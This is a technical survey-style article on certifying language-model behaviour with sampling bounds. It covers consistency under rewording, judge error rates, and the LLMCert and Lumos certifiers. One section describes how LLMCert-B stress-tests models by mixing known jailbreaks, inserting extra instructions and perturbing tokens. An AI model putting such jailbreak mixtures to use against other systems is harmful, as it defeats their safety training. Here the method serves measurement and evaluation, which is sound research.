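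Lee and colleagues derive a general condition under which a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. For a judge with equal error rates in both directions, the condition requires those rates to be slightly lower than the inconsistency rate. If the inconsistency rate is 2%, the judge must be right at least 98.1% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

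### Other methods for imperfect judges

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds a certification test on the same equation. The test converts the failure rate it must rule out into the rate at which the judge would flag failures, then lowers the passing threshold to allow for uncertainty in a and b. The paper describes the error control as valid for finite samples, but its theorem adds a remainder that shrinks only with the square root of the sample sizes. Feng, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may be poor for rare failures and suggest Clopper–Pearson limits as future work. The three-way split above is one way to use those limits. Lee and colleagues' confidence interval also relies on a normal approximation.

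Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average verdict on a large sample and adds the average difference between human and judge labels on a small one. Feng and colleagues found that it usually detected acceptable models more often than their own test did. However, Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the share of changed answers differs between the two samples.

Changed answers are rare, so testers will want to collect extra ones for labelling, but doing so can bias prediction-powered inference. Suppose half of the labelled answers are changed ones, while the true rate among fresh variants is 2%. Suppose also that the judge wrongly flags a = 1% of agreeing answers and misses b = 10% of changed ones. It then flags 2.8% of the fresh variants. In the labelled sample it flags 45.5% of answers when 50% are changed, so prediction-powered inference adds the difference of 4.5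 percentage points and estimates 7.3%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 2%, because it uses the error rates for agreeing and changed answers separately.

That formula assumes that the judge has the same error rates on labelled and new answers. If the changed answers added to the labelled set are obvious and the real ones are subtle, the estimate of b will be too low. The risk of error is especially high for a certificate that covers a single question, because a judge that is accurate on average may misread that question's reference answer every time.

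*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines human and judge labels in one estimate and restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) lets the judge decline doubtful cases and uses Clopper–Pearson to bound the failure rate among the cases it judges. In a consistency certificate, a person would have to judge the declined cases, or the tester would have to count them as changed answers.

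### What two human audits found

Chaudhary and colleagues checked the bias detector in LLMCert-B, their certifier for demographic bias, against human verdicts on 490 pairs of responses, with three annotators per pair. The detector matched the majority in 76% of cases. When it flagged bias, people agreed 93% of the time, but it missed half of the pairs that people considered biased (b = 50%). Together these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 3% of the pairs that people considered unbiased (a ≈ 3%).

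In one set of tests, the certificates for GPT-4 had an average upper limit of 20% on biased responses. Accounting for errors of that size, by putting a = 3% and b = 50% into the formula, raises that limit to about 36%. This figure is rough because it treats the audit's error rates as exact and assumes they apply to GPT-4 on those prompts.

Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates probably make models look less biased than they are. Combining many observations smooths out only random variation in the detector's errors, although they suggest that it often smooths out the errors in general. A detector that misses half of all biased pairs will miss about half of them however large the sample is. The human judgments used as the standard for the detector are also disputable, since Chaudhary and colleagues considered some of its apparent false alarms to be real bias.

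In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) audited the judge in LLMCert-T, which certifies how often an AI agent picks a suitable software tool. Two of them labelled 200 outcomes without seeing the judge's verdicts, and a third person settled 13 disagreements. The judge agreed with the final labels on 186 outcomes, or 93%. It passed 8 unsuitable choices and rejected 6 suitable ones.

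LLMCert-T reports an upper limit on success, so when the judge passes unsuitable choices, the limit is too high, which errs on the safe side. When Yeon and colleagues subtracted the estimated number of wrongly passed choices, the limit fell from 20% to 18% on one test and to 15% on another. They did not add back the suitable choices that the judge had rejected, which would raise the limit again. On the first test, the audit found one error of each kind in 40 outcomes, so the two adjustments would cancel. With so few audited outcomes, the adjustments show how sensitive the limits are to judging errors but are not guaranteed to correct them.

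Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how well a judge detects rare changes. If 2% of answers change, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 98% of the time and misses every change. *SciEGQA* (2025) reports that a majority vote of five recent models agreed with people on 184 of 200 answers, but a tester can't correct a certificate with that figure alone. An audit should report the two error rates separately and include enough changed answers to estimate b.

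### Judges are sensitive to wording too

A language-model judge can change its verdict when someone rewords its instructions, which is the same fault the certificate is meant to measure. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models an original judging prompt and four paraphrases across a range of rating tasks. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Repeating an identical prompt at nearly zero temperature gave 0.89. Rewording the prompt lowered this to 0.24 in the paper's headline figure and 0.40 in its breakdown by task. Human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

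Many of those tasks used rating scales, while a certificate needs only a yes-or-no judgment. On yes-or-no tasks, the original prompt matched the consensus of the five prompts in 94.7% of cases, but the remaining 5.3% is still above the 3.9% limit in the running example. The task closest to judging whether answers agree was checking answers against a known correct one, where kappa ranged from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B.

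*JudgeSense* found that rewording a prompt reduced agreement more than rerunning the same prompt did, for almost every judge and task. In a small test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges compared responses to ten questions under two equivalent prompts, with 20 runs each. The majority verdict changed between prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question.

The error rates a and b apply only to a particular judge model with its prompt and settings. A tester who rewords the judge's prompt after the audit needs a new audit. Trying several judge prompts and keeping the one that gives the best certificate would also bias the result, so Feng and colleagues recommend using separate data to choose the judge.

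A vote across several reworded prompts can make the judge more consistent. Subasic and colleagues found that verdicts backed by more than half of the prompts matched human ratings better than simple averages did, although on rating scales the prompts often produced no such majority. For a certificate, the tester has to measure the error rates of the whole voting procedure, as for a single judge.

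## Certifiers built for language models

Researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and their collaborators have built several certifiers from these parts. LLMCert-B bounds how often a model treats demographic groups without bias, and a second certifier bounds how often a model answers reading-comprehension questions correctly. Lumos is a programming language for writing certifiers of both kinds. None of them bounds the inconsistency rate under rewording, but all three draw prompts from a distribution defined by a program, and a consistency certificate can do the same.

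### How LLMCert-B works

Chaudhary and colleagues started with 250 unfinished sentences about professions from BOLD, a dataset for studying bias in generated text. They turned each sentence into two prompts, one asking the model to complete it about a man and the other about a woman. Questions where gender should affect the answer, such as how to prepare for becoming a parent, don't qualify. Each pair of prompts gets its own certificate:

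1. The program draws a random prefix and puts it in front of both prompts.
2. The target model answers the two prompts separately.
3. A bias detector examines the two responses and labels the pair biased or unbiased.
4. After 50 such draws, the Clopper–Pearson method turns the number of unbiased pairs into a two-sided 95% interval.

The two responses in a pair share a prefix, so they aren't independent. This doesn't invalidate the certificate, because each pair counts as a single result. LLMCert-B needs no reference answer because it compares the responses with each other.

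There are three families of prefixes:

- Random prefixes are gibberish: 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the program picks uniformly from the model's vocabulary.
- Mixture prefixes start from a known jailbreak, a text that tries to make a model ignore its safety training. Between its instructions, the program inserts instructions from other jailbreaks, each with 20% probability. It then replaces about 1% of the tokens at random.
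- Soft prefixes add a little random noise to the numbers that represent the jailbreak inside the model. They require access to the model's internals, so they only work for open models.

Chaudhary and colleagues note that a random prefix could be any jailbreak of the same length, including an undiscovered one. But with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible prefixes, so 50 draws will practically never include a jailbreak that depends on particular words. A high bound for random prefixes therefore shows that the model handles gibberish well, but doesn't show that it resists attacks.

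The models tested are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The table gives the share of unbiased pairs on BOLD. The last two columns give the average of the 250 lower bounds and the average of the 250 upper bounds.

| Model | No prefix | Unmodified jailbreak | Random prefixes | Mixture prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 93–100% | 92–100% |
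| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 41.0% | 92–100% | 22–42% |

GPT-4 looked almost perfectly unbiased without a prefix and with the unmodified jailbreak. Only the mixtures revealed bias, so a test with a fixed list of known jailbreaks could have missed it. But mixing doesn't always make a jailbreak stronger. On a second dataset, about racial stereotypes, GPT-3.5 was unbiased 57% of the time with the unmodified jailbreak and 66% to 88% of the time with mixtures.

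### Bias or random variation

LLMCert-B samples responses at a temperature of 1 and has no baseline from rerunning the same prompt, so some of the pairs it flags may differ by chance. This risk is clearest on the stereotype dataset, where the detector flags a set of responses if the model agrees with a stereotype about one group but not about another. A model that ignored the group and agreed or disagreed at random with equal probability would be flagged half the time.

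With three groups instead of two, the detector would flag the same coin-flipping model 75% of the time. Chaudhary and colleagues tried three groups with Mistral-7B and soft prefixes, and the average bounds fell from 46–73% to 20–46%. They attribute part of this drop to the detector rather than to the model.

They also varied the temperature for Mistral on 100 of the BOLD sentences, and the average bounds barely changed. This is some evidence that random variation wasn't the main cause of the flagged pairs on BOLD, though a rerun baseline would have tested this directly.

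### Why the lower bound stops at 93%

If all 50 pairs are unbiased, the lower end of the two-sided interval is 0.025^(1/50), or 92.9%, which is the highest lower bound any model can get from 50 draws. With random prefixes, all nine models had an average lower bound of 92% or 93% on BOLD, so this test can't rank them. It also can't confirm a figure like GPT-4's 99.8%, because a model that gave biased responses to 7% of prefixes would still produce 50 unbiased pairs 2.7% of the time.

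A lower bound of 99% requires 368 clean draws. Chaudhary and colleagues chose 50 draws because the average bounds for Mistral changed little with larger samples. That is reasonable for a model that often fails, but sample size matters more for one that rarely does. Going from 50 clean draws to 100 lowers the upper bound on the rate of bias from 7.1% to 3.6%.

### What an average of 250 intervals guarantees

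Each of the 250 intervals has a 95% guarantee for its own pair of prompts, so on average up to 12 or 13 of them could be false. A Bonferroni correction would make all 250 hold at once with 95% confidence, but it would lower the bound for a clean sample from 93% to 83%.

If every pair of prompts was given its own fresh prefixes, the errors in the 250 samples largely cancel when the intervals are averaged, so the averaged interval almost certainly contains the average rate for the 250 pairs. Its real confidence is far above 95%, so it is much wider than it needs to be. GPT-4's averaged interval is 16 percentage points wide, whereas applying Hoeffding's inequality to all 12,500 draws together would give a 95% interval around the observed share that is only 2.4 points wide.

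The average also hides differences between prompts, although the width of Mistral's interval is evidence of them. If 16 of 50 pairs (32%) are unbiased, a single Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 20% to 47%, a width of 27 points. Mistral's averaged interval has the same center but is only 20 points wide. Intervals are narrower when the unbiased share is close to 0% or 100%, so Mistral must have been much more biased on some sentences than on others. A company that uses prompts like these would want to know which sentences, but it can't learn that from the average.

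Chaudhary and colleagues picked the 250 sentences at random from BOLD's section on professions, so a tester can extend the result to that whole section. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the 250 sentences, gives the extended result a margin of 8.6 points either side.

### Certifying correct answers

In *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2026) draw a new question each time instead of a new prefix. Their questions come from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between named things. One link might connect a fictional character to the actor who played the part, and another the actor to a birth date. The figures below come from the preprint, *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024), which calls the certifier LLMCert-C.

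For general knowledge they used Wikidata5m, a graph of about 5 million Wikipedia subjects. Each certificate covers questions that start from one fixed subject, and the program builds a prompt as follows:

1. It picks a path length at random, then follows random links from the subject. If more than one answer would fit the resulting question, it tries another path.
2. It writes the path as a question, choosing at random among synonyms for the subject and the links. One example starts at Chandler Bing, follows "actor" and then "birth date", and asks what comes next.
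3. It collects text about everything on the path, so that the model can find the answer by reading.
4. In the harder setting, it adds a distractor and shuffles the passages. A distractor is text about something that shares the right kind of link but lies off the path, such as a second actor who played the same character but has no birth date in the graph.
5. It lists several possible answers, one of them correct, and a simple text match checks the model's choice.

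The medical version uses PrimeKG, a graph of diseases, drugs and their relations. Chaudhary and colleagues wrote nine question patterns for it, such as which drug treats one disease but is unsafe for patients with another. Each pattern has at least five wordings. PrimeKG has only one name for each drug or disease, so the questions don't use synonyms for those names.

They tested eight models, five of them also in a compressed form, with 250 prompts per certificate at 95% confidence. There were 50 certificates per model and setting for Wikidata5m and nine for PrimeKG. These are the average bounds on the share of correct answers for some of the models:

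| Model | General, plain | General, with distractors | Medical, plain | Medical, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80–89% | 64–75% | 97–100% | 92–98% |
| GPT-4o | 80–89% | 62–74% | 97–100% | 85–95% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 72–83% | 43–56% | 96–99% | 89–96% |
| Phi-3 (14B) | 54–66% | 33–45% | 93–98% | 75–85% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 43–55% | 27–39% | 80–89% | 70–80% |

Distractors clearly made the general questions harder. The upper bounds with distractors were below the lower bounds without them for 11 of the 13 model versions on the general questions, but for only 4 of 13 on the medical ones. These results don't fully support Chaudhary and colleagues' statement that this happens consistently. The drop also has more than one cause, because the harder setting includes the distractors among the answer options. A model might ignore a distracting passage and still choose the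 distractor as its answer.

They also compare the certificates with an ordinary benchmark of 50 fixed questions per certificate, and conclude that benchmarks inflate performance. But the benchmark had no distractors, and its scores mostly fall inside the intervals for the plain setting. GPT-4o, for example, scored 88% on the benchmark, and its interval in the plain setting was 80% to 89%. The lower numbers come from harder prompts, which a benchmark could also include.

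Newer models still make mistakes on questions about graphs. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), a benchmark that surrounds such questions with unrelated text, GPT-5.6 Luna at low reasoning effort answered 74% of the multiple-choice questions correctly (interval 67% to 80%). The task differs too much from LLMCert-C's for the scores to show how far models have improved.

### Correct answers and unchanged answers

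A certificate of correctness needs a true answer for every prompt. LLMCert-C takes these answers from the graph, which lets the program create new questions without anyone writing an answer key. A consistency certificate needs only a reference answer, so it also works for questions whose true answer nobody knows.

LLMCert-C also changes the question along with its wording, so a low bound may only mean that the questions are hard. A tester could use the same program to certify consistency by fixing one path and varying only the synonyms, the order of the passages and the distractors. The tester would then count answers that differ from the reference answer.

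Bounds on correctness give some information about consistency. Suppose each question has one correct answer, and a model answers a share c of the questions correctly when they are plain and a share d when distractors are added. The answer must change on at least c − d of the questions, because at least that share goes from right to wrong. It can change on at most (1 − c) + (1 − d), because whenever the answer changes, at least one of the two answers is wrong.

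If we treat the average bounds as exact limits, GPT-4o's answers to the medical questions changed in between 2% and 18% of cases, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's answers to the general questions changed in between 16% and 85%. We can therefore infer a lot about a model's consistency from its correctness when it is nearly always right, but very little otherwise.

### Writing the sampler as a program

Programs like these are easy to get wrong, and a reader who wants to know what a certificate covers has to find the distribution among the rest of the code. Lumos separates the two. Its programs describe how to draw one prompt and judge one result, and the language takes care of repeating the draw and computing the bound. This is a simplified version of the program that Chaudhary and colleagues give for LLMCert-B:

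```
estimateProb 0.05 1000 "Clopper-Pearson":
    prefix  := random_prefix()
    prompt1 := prefix + "Finish this text about a male engineer: ..."
    prompt2 := prefix + "Finish this text about a female engineer: ..."
    toEstimate(J({L(prompt1), L(prompt2)}) = 1)
```

The first line sets the accepted risk, the number of draws and the type of bound. L is the target model and J is the judge, which returns 1 if the two responses show no bias. Lumos runs the indented lines 1,000 times and applies the Clopper–Pearson method to the results. If every result is 1, the lower bound is 99.6%.

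To certify consistency, prompt1 and prompt2 can be two random wordings of one question, and J can check whether the answers agree. The program then bounds the pairwise agreement rate. Every run draws two new wordings, so the pairs are independent. Anything above the first line, such as a reference answer or a fixed question, stays the same for every draw, while anything below it varies.

Like LLMCert-C, Lumos builds prompts from graphs. The programmer gives each item in the graph a weight, and the program picks items with probability proportional to their weights, then puts them into a template. This method can also produce the mixture prefixes. For each extra instruction, the graph has one item with the text and one blank item, and the program includes the instruction if it picks the item with the text.

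The main advantage of a programmed distribution is that anyone can read it. A reader of LLMCert-C's program can see, for example, that it picks path lengths with equal probability, and can object if real users mostly ask short questions. The tester can then change the weights and issue a new certificate. But templates and synonym lists contain only the variation the programmer thought of. LLMCert-T, the certifier for tool selection, uses a language model to write variants instead.

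Chaudhary and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write Lumos programs from plain descriptions. It wrote correct programs for all the specifications in the paper, and they were about half as long as equivalent Python code. But the researchers had to revise the descriptions up to three times, and they checked the programs by hand. That check remains necessary because a program can run without errors and still describe the wrong distribution.

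### A readable program can still test the wrong thing

Chaudhary and colleagues also used Lumos to test two small vision models on simulated driving scenes. One question was whether a right turn was possible. Qwen2-VL-7B answered it correctly in 78% to 88% of clear scenes but only 3% to 10% of rainy ones, which the researchers describe as a critical safety failure.

The turn was possible in every scene of this test, so every error was a refusal to turn. In the example shown, the model called the turn inadvisable because of poor visibility, which is overcautious but hardly dangerous. The bounds on the model's answers may be right, but they don't measure safety, because a model that always answered yes would have scored 100% even if it couldn't see the road.

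The sample size is also unclear. Chaudhary and colleagues say they used 200 samples per certificate, but the 83.2% accuracy they report in clear weather would require 166.4 correct answers out of 200.

### What independent draws require of the programmer

Lumos can guarantee part of the independence that the bounds need. It starts every run from the same state, so nothing left over from one draw can affect the next, and it gives each run new random numbers. But the target model, the judge and any other outside tools run beyond its control. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore set two conditions for outside tools:

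- Tools must be stateless, which means that they keep no memory between runs. A language-model judge needs a new session for every verdict, and no tool may store a response and reuse it.
- Tools must be immutable, which means that the same input always has the same probabilities of each output. The output itself may still be random.

These conditions are easy to break by accident. Many programs save responses to avoid paying twice for the same prompt. If the test repeats a wording, the program reuses the saved response instead of sampling a new one, so the model looks more consistent than it is. A chat service that remembers earlier conversations also violates the first condition. The second condition fails if the provider updates the target model during the test, since the certificate then covers a mixture of two models.

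Lumos doesn't detect any of this. For tools that transform prompts, it checks only that the output has the right type, such as text. The programmer has to turn off caching and memory, request a fixed model version, and record these settings with the certificate.

### How strong the guarantee is

Chaudhary and colleagues argue in *Lumos* that black-box statistical certification, which needs only a model's inputs and outputs, gives the strongest guarantees attainable in real deployments. They say that methods that analyze a network's internal calculations become too slow and imprecise for large models, require parameters that companies keep secret, and need new work for every new architecture. Their other reason is that isolated failures are inevitable among so many possible prompts.

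The argument from secrecy applies only to outsiders studying a closed model, since a company can inspect its own model and anyone can inspect an open one. *Lumos* itself includes an experiment that combines sampling with BEAVER, a tool that computes guaranteed bounds on a model's possible responses to a single prompt.

The last reason depends on how many variants there are. If a question has three words with ten synonyms each, there are only 1,000 wordings. When the model's output is deterministic, a tester can run all of them and know the exact inconsistency rate. This is a stronger result than any sample gives, and it still requires only inputs and outputs. Sampling becomes necessary when there are too many variants to list. Methods for proving robustness to synonym swaps have had trouble with larger sets. Wang, Jin and colleagues criticize the existing methods for loose bounds and heavy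 computation, which supports part of the argument in *Lumos*.

For some tasks, a guarantee about each answer is possible. *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes training models to prove to a separate checking program that each output is correct. A user can then reject any answer that fails the check, whereas a certificate only describes how often answers go wrong. But this approach requires a specially trained model and a task where correctness can be proved, which excludes most everyday questions.

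It is easier to defend the narrower claim that random sampling is the most practical way for an outsider to get a guarantee when they can only send prompts to a large commercial model and want to cover more wordings than anyone could test. Even then, LLMCert-B's prefixes, LLMCert-C's graph questions and the simulated driving scenes are all artificial, and none measures how often a model fails with its actual users.

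## When a language model writes the variants

A sampler built from templates can produce only the rewordings that its programmer thought of. A language model writes more varied ones, and the same bound applies if the draws are independent. Independence requires a separate call to the generator for every variant, with new random numbers and no memory of earlier calls, and a generator that stays the same throughout the test. The number of variants that change the answer then follows a binomial distribution, which is the only assumption of the Clopper–Pearson method.

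The bound is therefore valid however unusual the generator is. If a generator writes every variant as a limerick, 6 changed answers in 300 draws still give a 95% limit of 3.9%, but that limit applies only to limericks from this generator.

The generator includes the model that writes the variants, its prompt, its temperature and any filters. Suppose the generator chooses between two wordings, the choice depends on a single word, and the target model's answer changes only on the second wording. If the generator picks the second wording 10% of the time at a temperature of 1, it picks it 1.2% of the time at 0.5 and 25% of the time at 2. The inconsistency rate changes by the same amounts, even though the target model stays the same.

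A certificate must therefore record all these settings. For LLMCert-T, their certifier for tool selection, Yeon and colleagues published the generator's prompts, its temperature of 0.8, the rule for retrying malformed outputs, and every label and character substitution that a program applies afterward.

### How draws stop being independent

The most common mistake is asking for several paraphrases at once. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 for up to five paraphrases per call, in order of preference. This suits their purpose of finding one good paraphrase of each sentence, but the paraphrases aren't independent draws, because each depends on those before it.

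Asking the model for a list of variants also changes their distribution. If a model would write the same paraphrase in 80% of separate calls, that paraphrase appears only once in a list of five different ones, so its share falls to 20%. A tester can still use lists by requesting a new one for every draw and picking one item from it at random. The draws are then independent, and the certificate covers variants picked this way.

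Chataigner and colleagues also set the temperature to zero, so that others could reproduce their results. At that setting, 300 calls to the generator for one question would produce practically the same paraphrase every time, and the certificate would cover only that wording. A temperature of zero is acceptable if the tester draws a new question at random each time, because the randomness then comes from the questions.

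Removing duplicates can invalidate a certificate. Suppose a generator writes one common paraphrase 90% of the time and each of 100 rare ones 0.1% of the time. If the target model's answer changes only on the common paraphrase, the true inconsistency rate is 90%. In 300 draws, the tester gets about 270 copies of the common paraphrase and about 26 different rare ones. Removing duplicates leaves 27 variants with one changed answer, which gives a Clopper–Pearson upper limit of about 16%.

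*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) removes duplicates in this way, though not for a certificate of this kind. Any filter that compares a variant with earlier ones makes the draws dependent. The paper also discards paraphrases identical to the original question, which leaves the draws independent because the filter examines each variant separately, although any such filter changes the distribution. If the target model is deterministic, the tester can save money by reusing its answer to a repeated wording, but must count that answer every time the wording appears.

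A provider may also update the generator during the test without telling anyone. If 150 draws come from the old version, with an inconsistency rate of 1%, and 150 from the new version, with a rate of 7%, the average is 4%. An upper limit of 5% is then correct for the average but too low for the new version. Testers can avoid this problem with an open model by keeping a copy. Yeon and colleagues recorded the exact revision of each open model they used, but for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash they could record only the query dates.

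### Do the variants keep the meaning?

A certificate for a generator also counts paraphrases that accidentally changed the question. Suppose a share v of the variants preserve the meaning, and the overall inconsistency rate is q. The rate among these valid variants is at most q / v, which it reaches if all the changed answers came from them. If at least 95% of the variants are valid, the 3.9% limit becomes 3.9% / 0.95, or about 4.1%. The limit rises to 4.9% at 80% validity and 7.8% at 50%.

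The adjustment is small because invalid variants usually raise the model's measured inconsistency rate. If a paraphrase changes the question, the answer ought to change too. If 5% of the variants were invalid, a perfectly consistent model would have an inconsistency rate of about 5%, and with 15 changes in 300 draws its limit would be 7.6%. Better paraphrases can therefore lower the certified limit much more than the adjustment raises it.

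The tester has to estimate v, which uses up some of the accepted risk. Suppose people check 200 randomly chosen variants and accept 190. If the tester assigns 1 percentage point of the 5% risk to this audit, v is at least 90.2%. The remaining 4 points give a limit of about 4.0% on the overall rate, so the limit for valid variants is about 4.5%.

Faghih and colleagues had five people check about 1,250 pairs of questions and decide whether both "ask the exact same thing". These verdicts matched the automatic checks in 92.4% of cases for GSM8K (school mathematics), 94.6% for MATH-500, 96.9% for SimpleQA and 98.0% for TruthfulQA, a second set of factual questions. If the audited pairs had all passed the automatic checks, these percentages are also the shares of valid paraphrases. Even the lowest share would raise a 3.9% limit to only 4.2%.

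These figures are averages over many questions. A certificate for one question needs an audit of that question's variants, because a generator that is usually reliable may misread a particular question and repeat the mistake in most of its paraphrases.

Chataigner and colleagues found much lower validity in an audit of 4,452 paraphrases. When they asked for a change from active to passive voice or the reverse, only about 33% of GPT-4o's paraphrases and 39% of DeepSeek's were valid. But they defined validity more strictly, since a paraphrase also had to sound natural and follow the instructions. More than half of the errors in these voice changes were failures to follow instructions, such as changing a word that should have stayed the same. Many of those paraphrases would be acceptable in a consistency test.

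People also disagree about validity. For synonym substitutions, the two main annotators had a Cohen's kappa (on the same scale as Fleiss' kappa) of 0.23 for GPT-4o and 0.16 for DeepSeek. For changes of preposition, their kappa was 0.76 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for DeepSeek. A certificate should therefore include the question the annotators answered, since a different definition of validity can give a very different v.

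Xin and colleagues conclude that their paraphrases largely preserve the meaning, but they had no human audit and relied on similarity scores from an embedding model. The average similarity between original and reworded questions was between 0.81 and 0.87 for Qwen3-8B on two of the datasets, but only 0.37 for Llama-3.1-8B on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Such scores are weak evidence that meaning was preserved, since embedding models can also give high scores to answers that contradict each other.

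### What a filter does to the distribution

If a filter removes a fifth of the raw variants, the certificate covers only the other four fifths. A 3.9% limit on the filtered variants would allow a rate of up to 0.8 × 3.9% + 20%, or about 23%, across all the raw variants. This matters only if the filter removes valid but unusual wordings along with changes of meaning, because the target model may misread those wordings too.

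Faghih and colleagues remove paraphrases that share at least 80% of their words with the original, measured against the shorter text. This probably raises the inconsistency rate, because small edits tend to change fewer answers. They also remove any paraphrase that GPT-4.1-mini or an entailment classifier doesn't label as equivalent, which probably lowers the rate.

Results with a stricter filter suggest how much faulty paraphrases contribute to the measured inconsistency. When GPT-5 also had to accept each paraphrase, the average number per mathematics question fell from 8.4 to 7.3. The share of questions where the original verdict differed from the majority verdict fell from 2.7% to 1.3% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 4.1% to 2.9% for Qwen3-32B. This share barely changed for weaker models, and for the smallest Qwen3 model it rose from 17.7% to 18.8%. Faulty paraphrases may therefore affect only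 around 1% of questions, which is negligible for a weak model but can be half of the measured inconsistency for a strong one.

A filter can also exclude wordings in a particular dialect. Chataigner and colleagues checked whether paraphrases were natural language by measuring their perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts a text less well. They rejected any paraphrase with more than 2.5 times the perplexity of the original. For paraphrases in African American English, this check reduced agreement with the human annotators more than any other check did. They suggest that GPT-Neo, the model used to compute perplexity, may be biased against the dialect. A certificate based on that filter would cover fewer wordings in that dialect, and readers could not tell this from its percentage.

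The generator also includes the rules for handling failed paraphrases. If no paraphrase passes, Chataigner and colleagues keep the original sentence. Xin and colleagues try a stricter prompt and then make a fixed edit, such as changing "Which of the following" to "Which option". Unmodified originals can't change a deterministic model's answer, so if they make up a fifth of the variants, a 5% inconsistency rate on the real paraphrases would appear as 4%.

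### From the generator's wordings to real users' wordings

Users phrase their questions differently from the generator. Someone with the shirt problem might type "2 blue half white total??", while the generator writes complete sentences. A certificate for the generator's prompts applies to users' prompts only with an assumption about how much the two distributions differ.

Let G(w) be the probability that the generator produces wording w, and U(w) the probability that a user does. Let c(w) be the probability that the target model's answer to that wording counts as changed. The two inconsistency rates are

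q_G = Σ G(w) c(w) and q_U = Σ U(w) c(w).

Suppose no wording is more than five times as likely from users as from the generator, so that U(w) ≤ 5 G(w) for every w. Each term in the second sum is then at most five times the matching term in the first, so q_U is at most 5 q_G. A limit of 3.9% for the generator becomes about 20% for users. The largest value of U(w) / G(w) is called the maximum density ratio.

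The other common measure is the *total variation distance*, which is the sum of U(w) − G(w) over all wordings that users are more likely to produce than the generator is. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no wording in common. Because c(w) is never more than 1, the user rate can exceed the generator rate by at most this distance. If the distance is 0.1, the limit for users is 3.9% + 10%, or about 14%.

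Neither limit can be improved without more information. If the distance between the generator's output and what users write is 0.1, the target model could fail on a set of wordings that makes up 3.9% of the generator's output and 13.9% of what users write.

The guarantee does not cover wordings that the generator never produces. The density ratio is infinite for these wordings, and the sample contains no information about them. If 8% of users write in a style that the generator never uses, the target model could change its answer for all of them, which would add 8 percentage points to the user rate.

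### Which of these quantities can a tester estimate?

For an open generator without filters, the tester can compute G(w) by multiplying the probabilities of each successive word. U(w) is much harder to estimate, because most wordings occur once or never in any collection of user messages. The maximum density ratio depends on the most extreme wording, which may not appear in either sample, so the tester can't put an upper limit on it from samples alone.

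Total variation distance has the same problem. Even if 300 user messages and 300 generated paraphrases have no wording in common, the two distributions could be identical, since both could be spread over millions of sentences. But a tester can show that the distance is large. If a classifier can tell user messages from generated ones with accuracy A, given equal numbers of each, the distance is at least 2A − 1. An accuracy of 70% implies a distance of at least 0.4, and the limit for users is then no better than 44%. An accuracy close to 50% doesn't prove that the distance is small, because a better classifier might find differences.

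Testers can estimate how common broad types of wording are more easily than how common each exact wording is. Suppose 80% of users write standard English and 20% make typing errors, and separate certificates give limits of 2% and 15% for the two groups. If the generator accurately imitates the users in each group, the limit for all users is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 15% = 4.6%. For both limits to hold at once, testers have to divide the accepted risk between them.

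Chataigner and colleagues' results show why the mix of rewording types matters. When they changed the grammatical voice, the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B on questions about disability fell by 7.3% relative to the original wording. With paraphrases written without instructions about what kind of change to make, it fell by 3.5%. They argue that these unguided paraphrases don't resemble real users' writing, but they had no user data for comparison. Their evidence is indirect and relies on their own imperfect filters, which classified most of the paraphrases as formal rewrites or synonym substitutions.

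Faghih and colleagues describe their measurements as lower bounds on instability in real use, because real queries vary more than their filtered paraphrases. This is plausible, but their filter removes near-copies of the original question. If many users write near-copies, real inconsistency could be lower than they measured.

Where privacy rules allow it, the best solution is to replace the generator with a random sample of real user messages that ask the same question. Clopper–Pearson then gives a limit that applies directly to users, with no assumption about density ratios or distances. But this requires hundreds of messages with the same meaning, and few questions are asked that often.

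### Conformal prediction with paraphrases

Xin and colleagues study how paraphrasing affects a different statistical guarantee, the one provided by conformal prediction. This method produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. To build the set, a tester first computes a score for the correct answer to each of many calibration questions. A higher score means that the model rates the answer as less plausible. The tester then sets a cutoff that about 90% of these scores fall below. For a new question, the set contains every answer with a score at or below the cutoff.

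This works if the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning that their order carries no information. Exchangeability can fail if the new question has been reworded but the calibration questions have not. Xin and colleagues try to restore it by scoring every question through its paraphrases. The system writes six paraphrases of each question, and a small classifier estimates the probability of each answer from the language model's internal state. An answer's score is 1 minus its average probability across the paraphrases.

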